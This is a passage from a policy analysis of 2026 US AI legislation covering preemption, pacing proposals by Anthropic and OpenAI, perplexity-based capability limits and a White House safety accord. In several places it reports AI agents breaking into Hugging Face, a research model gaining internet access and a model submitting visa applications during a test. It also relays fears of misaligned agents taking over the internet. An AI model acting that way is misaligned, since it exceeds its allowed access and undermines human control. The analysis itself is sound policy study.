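- **Preemption.** It should be narrow, and the company would revise wording that was "not precise enough". States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.
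- **Blocking.** Courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, but so large a power needs protection against abuse.
- **Thresholds.** The numbers came from California, and it was probably time to reconsider them.
- **Missing parts.** Anthropic was still working on stricter incident reports, on how to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, and on pacing.

After the suspension of Fable 5 and the dispute with the Pentagon, the company had good reason to want a judge involved, because a secretary who can suspend a model without one can also threaten to do so for political reasons.

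Mowshowitz took that risk seriously but thought the proposal had the order wrong. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterward, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He also noted that workplace safety law, one of Cimino's comparisons, lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Anthropic could have borrowed that rule. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are another solution, but they go far in the opposite direction because a developer generally could not challenge one in court until a final order replaced it.

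Hashim attributes the draft to the company's experience with "a capricious executive branch". That is plausible, but Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's export controls. If so, the draft would have made it harder for the government to stop a model for safety reasons while leaving in place the export controls that had hurt Anthropic.

### A minimum for the states

Trahan moved the other way on November 19, when she published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption". The federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but keeping those that protect people better. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill still relied on independent organizations to evaluate models and gave the government power to block them, but it set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI and MONITOR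 bills that followed in December also kept stronger state laws in place.

Courts would have to decide what "more protective" means. New York's law has higher fines for repeat violations than California's, but a narrower definition of an incident than the July FRONTIER Act. A judge comparing whole laws would have to decide how much weight each part deserved. Comparing one provision at a time would be easier, and New York could keep its fines while the federal definition of an incident replaced the state's. But companies would then face a mixture of state and federal rules, which they wanted preemption to end.

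### Minimum or maximum?

Legislators can treat a company's draft as a minimum, reasoning that the law should require at least what a developer would accept. They can also treat it as a maximum, because it is awkward to demand more than the company best known for supporting regulation says is necessary. Mowshowitz feared the second, since he read the draft as a statement of what Anthropic would settle for, which others would then bargain down.

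The effect of a company's proposal depends on which other proposals legislators are considering. Suppose they always settle halfway between the loosest and strictest serious proposals, on a strictness scale from 0 to 10. Trade groups want 2, and a company proposes 6. If the strictest proposal so far was a 4, the company's proposal raises the result from 3 to 4. If there was already a bill at 8, and legislators drop it because the company's draft now seems like the reasonable strict position, the result falls from 5 to 4.

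Anthropic's two proposals fit this pattern fairly well. In early June, OpenAI's blueprint ruled out blocking power, and accounts of the Obernolte-Trahan draft mention none. Anthropic asked for it on June 10, and six weeks later it was in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's request may have contributed, although the suspension of Fable 5 gave legislators a separate reason to write rules for a power that officials were already using. In October, the FRONTIER Act was available as a stricter alternative, so Anthropic's weaker draft could mainly make the resulting law less strict.

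It does not appear to have done so. A month after the leak, Trahan's revision was more favorable to the states than the July bill. The most likely reasons are the Democrats' election victory in between and the summer's escapes by AI agents. The industry's position was also weakening. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into campaigns against AI regulation. The backlash against Anthropic's draft may have made strong preemption less respectable, but nobody has linked that backlash to Trahan's change.

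The figures of 50 people and $1 billion were copied unchanged from California law into the June draft, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill. This makes that part of the leaked bill more like a fixed standard than a minimum or a maximum. Negotiators tend to keep a number everyone has already accepted, even when, as Cimino conceded, it may be time to reconsider it.

The revised bill also changes the original bargain, because companies would take on national duties and still face stricter state laws. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that doesn't limit regulation elsewhere. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version by December 4, though Trahan said they were still talking. To pass such a bill in the next Senate, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to accept a national law that leaves stronger state laws in place.

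## Calls by AI companies to slow down, and the bills that followed

None of the six main federal texts of 2026 would have limited how fast frontier models improve. But by early December, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for limits of some kind, and a new draft bill in Congress would have let a regulator impose them. Both companies had delayed some of their own training.

### The warnings of August and September

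OpenAI was the first to pause some of its training. Axios reported that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September while it put new safeguards in place, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

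The warning that alarmed Congress came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in the second week of September and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wanted AI companies to agree not to enter dangerous territory without transparent outside audits, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, wrote that Coxon was correct. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, said companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

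The Anthropic researchers' warning drew a broader response than earlier warnings from employees. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that it reached lawmakers who rarely took part in debates about AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who had tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, now spoke of a bill on "catastrophic risks". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of the House. While lawmakers were responding, OpenAI called on September 9 for mandatory national safety requirements.

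Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce those risks.

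Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check what a company does but does not slow the company down. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day that companies should "pace the frontier" and also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted his own 2023 warning, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), but he announced no change at xAI in those posts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction and said the details needed work.

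The federal government was less receptive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

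### The statements of November 30

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time suspending both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) went beyond inspection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security work could go ahead during that time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei described these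 measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

He asked Congress for much more, including a wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. His requests differed in two ways from the draft bill that had leaked six weeks earlier. He now wanted regulators, not only judges, to be able to block training, internal use and release under a clear procedure. He also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Representative Lori Trahan had taken the same approach to state law in her revised FRONTIER Act, published 11 days earlier, so the company followed a legislator on that point.

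A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* asks for shared standards among developers but does not ask Congress to enforce them. The company had called for mandatory rules in September, so it may simply have left that subject out. As written, though, the proposal depends on every leading company agreeing to it.

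### Can perplexity measure how capable a model is?

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives the correct token a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. In general, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each correct token.

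Perplexity has an advantage over the threshold of 10^26 operations that defines a frontier model in state law. Companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, and that threshold misses those gains. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for perplexity as a common measure when the company published its own figures in November. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

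The same figures also show a weakness in limits based only on perplexity. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Such a limit would have missed nearly all of the progress in those years, because most of it came after pretraining, when the company taught its models to reason at length.

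Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose a passage is equally predictable under two models, so that the values of −ln p add up to 500 for each. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their averages are 2.0 and 2.5, which gives perplexities of about 7.4 and 12.2. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would fix this, but companies would still need a common test, and they could train their models on a public test text. OpenAI's published figures come from its own code.

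On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, because it can improve a model without lowering its perplexity. That would be awkward for OpenAI, whose August pause concerned reinforcement learning. OpenAI had partly anticipated the objection by proposing to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations".

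Anthropic had suggested three different measures in September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026): the share of its AI research that Claude leads, how well the company monitors its own agents, and how much computing power goes to safety. Claude's share of the research was 26%. In one week of July, safety received 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development. These measures would help a regulator see whether AI was taking over AI research or a company was neglecting safety. They would not show how capable a model is, so they could not replace perplexity as the basis for OpenAI's thresholds.

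### How much did the companies give up?

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its forecasters' median estimate was far smaller, at 2 to 3 days, or about one-seventeenth of six weeks.

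Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because he was describing the delay's harm to Anthropic and they were estimating its benefit to everyone. Suppose Anthropic would have built the first model with some dangerous ability on June 1, and OpenAI would have built one on June 4. If Anthropic slips to the middle of July, the ability appears only three days later than it would have, but Anthropic goes from first place to nearly six weeks behind. This example is only an illustration, and the forecasters' model may have produced its small number in other ways. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and Amodei expects that research to make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

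The 14-day wait also delays a company by less than 14 days, because its researchers keep working with the previous model. If a new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of W days sets the company back by W × (1 − 1/s) days. With a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait sets the company back about 5 days and a 90-day wait 30 days. With one that makes research ten times as fast, the 14-day wait sets it back almost 13 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI is doing most of the research, which is the situation the rule is meant to control.

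Outsiders cannot easily check the six-week delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay before November 30, telling investors in a share prospectus filed on October 26 that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. The company launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

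METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It reported on November 5 that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly to keep other companies from copying what was driving the speedup. The finding shows that Amodei's first essay had done little to slow the company by then. He could also argue from it that losing six weeks of work at the new speed is equivalent to losing twelve at the old one.

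Anthropic's other changes may cost it more than the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and other teams to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" but did not give a figure.

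### Why companies say they can't slow down alone

Much of the demand for common rules comes from each company's reluctance to stop while others continue. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by itself in February 2026, it argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A careful company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer. The AI Futures Project's estimate supports that argument.

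US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so a private pact among AI companies to delay new models might be illegal even if its purpose was safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver, NDTV Profit reported. He compared their talks to airlines working together on safety.

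Lehane and Amodei may have had different activities in mind. Companies can share a method for testing models without restricting competition, but an agreement not to train larger models before a set date is much closer to a production limit. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. As described, it would protect Lehane's talks better than Amodei's slowdown. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would not need to agree with one another.

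Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors, which he said sounded like "moat digging."

Some details of the proposals count against this explanation. Amodei wants his rules to apply only to frontier companies, so they would not apply to a small developer until it had nearly caught up. The waiting period would apply only to models that are much more capable than earlier ones, and the leading companies make most of those. He also asked for a legally required wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic was trying out. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would more likely ask for a law that matched its current practice.

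Ferguson's suspicion is harder to dismiss when applied to a shared limit on capability. If no company may go beyond a certain level, a challenger can match the leaders but cannot win their customers by building something better. The leaders would keep their existing customers and contracts, and could save money they would otherwise spend on staying ahead. OpenAI's plan to raise the limits over time would reduce this advantage, but whoever set the schedule would control when competition could resume.

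Trump made nearly the opposite complaint the day before Ferguson spoke, asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Taken literally, the two complaints can't both be true of the same rule, because a rule that bankrupts the leading companies doesn't protect them.

Amodei also endorsed three bills that would put costs on other companies. The bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there for 18 months. OpenAI supports them too. The bills fit the companies' argument, because American developers can slow down more safely if Chinese developers are short of chips. They would also protect Anthropic and OpenAI from Chinese competition.

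### What the bills would require

In the first week of December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. None of the three had become law by December 4.

The table compares the companies' November 30 proposals with the bills. Its description of the first two bills draws on the article by Hashim and colleagues. A dash means that the published accounts mention no provision on that subject.

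| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Sanders-Casar ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models | Government or licensed outsiders, plus evaluators inside companies | – | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organizations | – |
| When | At the start of training and internal use, and at release | Before each capability threshold | Before internal use and before release | Before release | – |
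| Who can stop a model | Regulators | – | Commerce secretary | A regulator, by withholding approval | Nobody may build superintelligence |
| Limit on speed | Wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency can extend | – | CAISI may limit growth in capabilities or inputs | – | Pause in advanced development |
| Limit on capability | Safety standards for each capability level | Limits relative to people, relaxed over time | Government safety standards | – | Permanent ban |
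| Liability | Existing fault-based rules stay | – | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against others | – | – |
| Stronger state laws | Mostly stay | – | Stay | Stay | – |

The SAFE AI Act is the bill closest to what Amodei requested. Hashim and colleagues call it the first to directly address pacing and recursive self-improvement. The bill would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, make companies set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and stay within them. CAISI could also require a specified amount of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Amodei would slow that research by making companies wait before using a new model to work on its successor.

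The draft would give CAISI more discretion than Amodei proposed. The agency could limit the "inputs" to development, which might include computing power, whereas he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing. OpenAI suggested something similar to the growth limit in 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* said that companies or governments could agree to hold growth in frontier capability to a certain rate per year. The company's 2026 statement is less specific because it gives no rate.

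The SAFE AI Act would use government employees as evaluators instead of Amodei's outside specialists, which might solve a problem with the voluntary version. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have withheld some of the access they promised evaluators because they want to protect their intellectual property. A company would find it harder to limit access for an official with a legal right to enter than for a nonprofit it invited.

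The draft conflicts with Amodei's position on liability. He thinks a company should pay for harm when it failed to take reasonable care, even if it complied with a safety law. Suppose a developer's agents break into another company's systems despite careful precautions. Under Amodei's standard, the victim would have to show that the developer had been careless. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, it would be enough that the model had done something unintended that harmed someone else. The draft's standard could encourage developers to take more precautions than a court would think to require, but it could also make them pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented.

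The MONITOR Act is based more on the government's recent actions than on the companies' proposals. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Officials had already imposed an informal version of this requirement in June, when they restricted OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6.

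Sanders and Casar share OpenAI's premise that society should limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, but their limit would be permanent. WLRN reports that their summary defined superintelligence partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Models already outperform people at many tasks, so a broad reading of that definition could cover existing products. Amodei rejects a ban because he thinks authoritarian countries might build such systems first and believes companies can build them safely. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar replied, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In November, however, Casar had said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which is much closer to the practice Amodei wants to slow.

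Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Trump signed it on January 1, 2027, most provisions would not apply until July 2028. Until then, companies' voluntary delays would be the only limits on the pace of AI development, apart from emergency halts, which the Commerce secretary could order almost immediately.

### Did the companies cause the bills?

Congress was already working on AI safety before the companies called for a slowdown. On July 23, days after the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bipartisan bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The Framework (2026) reports that two days earlier, Senator Mark Warner had unveiled a package that included safety tests before release. Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on September 3, before Coxon resigned and nine days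 before Amodei's first essay.

Voters wanted more regulation before AI companies called for a slowdown. Hendrix reported that in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier in 2026, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Politicians therefore had a reason to propose bills whether or not the companies supported them.

The companies had a better chance of influencing what the later bills said. In September, Amodei proposed giving evaluators the same access as employees and limiting the rate of progress, and both ideas appeared in the SAFE AI Act less than three months later. No earlier bill had dealt directly with pacing. This is good evidence that the September essay helped set the agenda, but it is weaker than the evidence from Anthropic's itemized letter on SB 1047, because nobody has traced a clause in the Act to a request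 from the company. Coxon had also asked for an agreement with outside audits before Amodei's essay, and six days after the essay, California's governor proposed placing verifiers inside companies. The November 30 statements probably came too late to affect the wording of a draft that appeared the same week.

The prospect of regulation may also have influenced the companies' positions. By November, the Democrats' victory and public concern had made a safety law more likely, and a company that expects a law has reason to help define it. This could explain why Amodei became more favorable to state laws after the election, but not his September essay, which he published seven weeks before the vote, when Trump opposed any slowdown and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

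The companies' support could still affect whether a bill passes. When the largest developers ask for limits on themselves, opponents find it harder to argue that any limit would destroy the industry. But the industry is divided. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September that market forces were enough to make companies innovate safely. OpenAI's support did not depend on how strict a bill was. When asked about the federal proposals that month, Lehane said the company would back "whatever we can get through".

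## The White House accord: a voluntary pledge while mandatory bills stall

Six companies signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House on September 29, 2026, two and a half weeks after Dario Amodei's first essay on slowing down. The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a mandatory safety bill, and one Republican blocked it. The pledge may have forestalled regulation, but only if it helped stop the bill or weakened demand for similar bills.

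### Four layers of control

The pledge is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the Trump administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems.
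2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives the reports of the internal and outside auditors.

On paper, the accord's third layer is more demanding than Illinois law, because its auditors should find out whether the safeguards work, while auditors in Illinois will check whether a company followed its own safety framework. The first layer also covers training and testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

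The accord has no penalties and gives the government no right to examine a model or read an audit. It also doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find, so if an auditor concluded that a company's controls had failed, the company could keep that between the auditor, its staff and its directors. The signers expected the four steps to give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In the 2023 White House commitments, by contrast, companies promised to report publicly on what models could do.

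Several large companies did not join the accord. Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. In the packaging experiments, participation by half an industry was not enough to prevent a law. The accord covers more than half of the leading US developers, but Microsoft and Amazon are large enough for critics to notice their absence.

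The signers also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would take the steps whether or not a law required them. A company that wanted only to prevent a law would have little reason to write that one may make sense. But "over time" sets no date, so a legislator who wants to wait can also quote the statement.

The signers probably had different motives. Forestalling regulation is a more plausible motive for Nvidia and Meta, which had argued against it, than for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were asking for a federal law.

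### Why the Senate did not pass Warner's bill

Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The table compares the accord with the bill as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes it.

| | Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Companies that sign | Frontier developers |
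| What they must do | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | Have safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release |
| Who sets the standards | The companies, which meet regularly to agree on them | The AI Safety Board |
| Incident reports | None to the government | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
| Can anyone enforce it? | No | Yes, the board's standards would be enforceable |

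Warner's earlier bill, introduced in July, would have required developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would have left incident reporting voluntary. In September, Warner called his new request "as pared down as possible", although it asked for access more than three weeks earlier than the July bill and made incident reports compulsory.

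He asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Under this procedure, a measure passes without a recorded vote if no senator objects. A single objection blocks the request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senators use the procedure mostly for uncontroversial business, because the ordinary route can take days of floor time and usually 60 votes to end debate. They also use it to make an opponent object in public. An objection doesn't defeat the bill or show how a majority would have voted.

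Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected to the bill for four reasons, according to Roll Call. He thought it gave the new board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as a race with China. He said he was still working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune.

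None of these reasons refers to the accord. Cruz's wish to involve judges resembles the draft bill that Anthropic was showing congressional offices, which would have let only a judge suspend a model, but no published account connects the two.

Warner's reasons did not depend on the accord either. In July, he planned to tell the Senate that the worst national security failures often come from recognizing a threat but waiting for a crisis before acting (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). By September, he wanted a law by the end of the year because he thought public worry about AI had reached a tipping point. He considered the Cruz-Klobuchar draft well meant but too focused on reporting incidents after they happen, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

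His co-sponsor Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, came closest to addressing the accord when he asked whether the Senate trusted companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves. That is an argument against voluntary pledges in general, and he could have made it a month earlier.

The shared date seems to be a coincidence. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner had planned to make his request on September 24, five days before the accord. On the 29th, he spoke before the White House released the text.

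The Senate was also stuck before the accord existed. On September 11, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far the Cruz-Klobuchar bill should go. The draft contained a duty of care for developers, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the early morning of September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar were both saying that no committee would act before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

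A similar request had failed on September 16, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy's bill was narrower than Warner's and came from the majority party, so Warner's would very probably have failed even without the accord.

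### How the House speaker used the accord

The accord had a more visible effect in the House. Asked about regulation after the White House meeting, Speaker Mike Johnson promised that Congress would keep deliberating and praised the industry's "statement of principles", which includes internal and external reviews. Roll Call notes that he did this instead of describing what a law should contain. When Trump was asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people."

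Johnson was using a voluntary commitment to answer demands for a law, which is how forestalling would work in practice. But he had held the same position before the accord, which gave him a better argument for it. In mid-September he said that an emergency session on AI would make the country "lose the race to China" and that companies bore responsibility for safety, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. He had also largely deferred to a president who opposed regulation, as Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported.

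Other Republicans were less satisfied. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina doubted that one meeting could solve the problem and saw it as the start of a process that might lead to some kind of certification. Josh Hawley of Missouri published an article that same Tuesday calling for mandatory tests before release.

### Should the industry write the rules?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued most bluntly for self-regulation. When AI executives asked for oversight in September, he told them to "go ahead" and be responsible, and to stop pretending they needed permission. Representative Roger Williams of Texas wanted to let the private sector compete and grow first.

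Supporters of voluntary pledges have a good argument that pledges take effect faster than laws. The signers agreed to hire auditors within about three months, while Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Companies can also change a testing method in a week, faster than a legislature can. Sacks's advice suits audits better than measures that would make a company lose its lead over rivals, because an audit is a small burden compared with a delay in training.

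Twenty campaign groups had taken the opposite view in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16. They included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the letter as ARI (2026). Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual. They made three demands:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
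- Independent audits of AI models should be mandatory.
- Federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed.

The letter came 13 days before the accord, in reaction to the summer's break-ins and to earlier promises, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators. The groups called such promises a step forward but thought the promises would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". One of the groups' demands was for mandatory independent audits. The accord included independent audits but did not make them mandatory.

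The groups' case is strongest on who sets the standard, because an auditor can't object to a weak rule the company wrote for itself. Their letter does not address Cruz and Paul's worry that officials might write the wrong standard into law while researchers are still working out how to test for loss of control.

### Deadlines for auditors and standards

The accord had no dates. The administration handed it to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had already taken its first "action" by then, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test.

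On December 3, the task force met the six companies and agreed on a timetable. The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI, for which Elon Musk had signed in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
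| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord's dates make it much easier to catch a company that does nothing. On January 1, reporters can ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. The timetable is less useful for judging whether the audits are good. As Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for finishing them. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to measure the controls against. Those standards are internal, which suggests each company will write its own.

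The last item is the loosest. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by January 31, so a company that held no meeting could still say it had tried.

### Promises and warnings in court

Nobody can sue a company simply for breaking the accord, but consumer protection law may give parts of it some legal force. Federal law and the laws of most states forbid businesses from deceiving customers about things that matter to them, and the Federal Trade Commission has long used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy promises.

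Suppose a signer tells customers in January that an independent auditor has checked its controls, when it has only signed a contract with one. A state attorney general could plausibly call that deceptive, since it is a false statement about a present fact. A company that sincerely promised an audit and later dropped the plan would be harder to pursue, because breaking a promise is not by itself deception. A company that said only that it "will aim to" get an audit would be even harder to pursue. Companies therefore have the same incentive to promise less as they do under SB 53.

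States would be more likely than Washington to enforce the accord, because the president presented it as an alternative to regulation. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies on the state's general unfair competition law.

AI companies' warnings about danger can matter in court as much as their promises. Florida's attorney general has used such warnings in court. In a negligence case, a warning can help show that a company knew about a risk, which makes it harder for the company to justify taking few precautions.

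The accord could be used in court against the companies that signed it. They wrote that they believed the controls and audits were "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". If one of them skipped the audit and its model then injured someone, the victim's lawyers could quote that sentence. They could also argue that six leading developers had agreed on what reasonable care involves, since courts often treat an industry's normal practice as evidence of it. A voluntary pledge can therefore raise the legal standard without a new statute, but the added legal risk also gives a cautious company a reason not to sign the next one.

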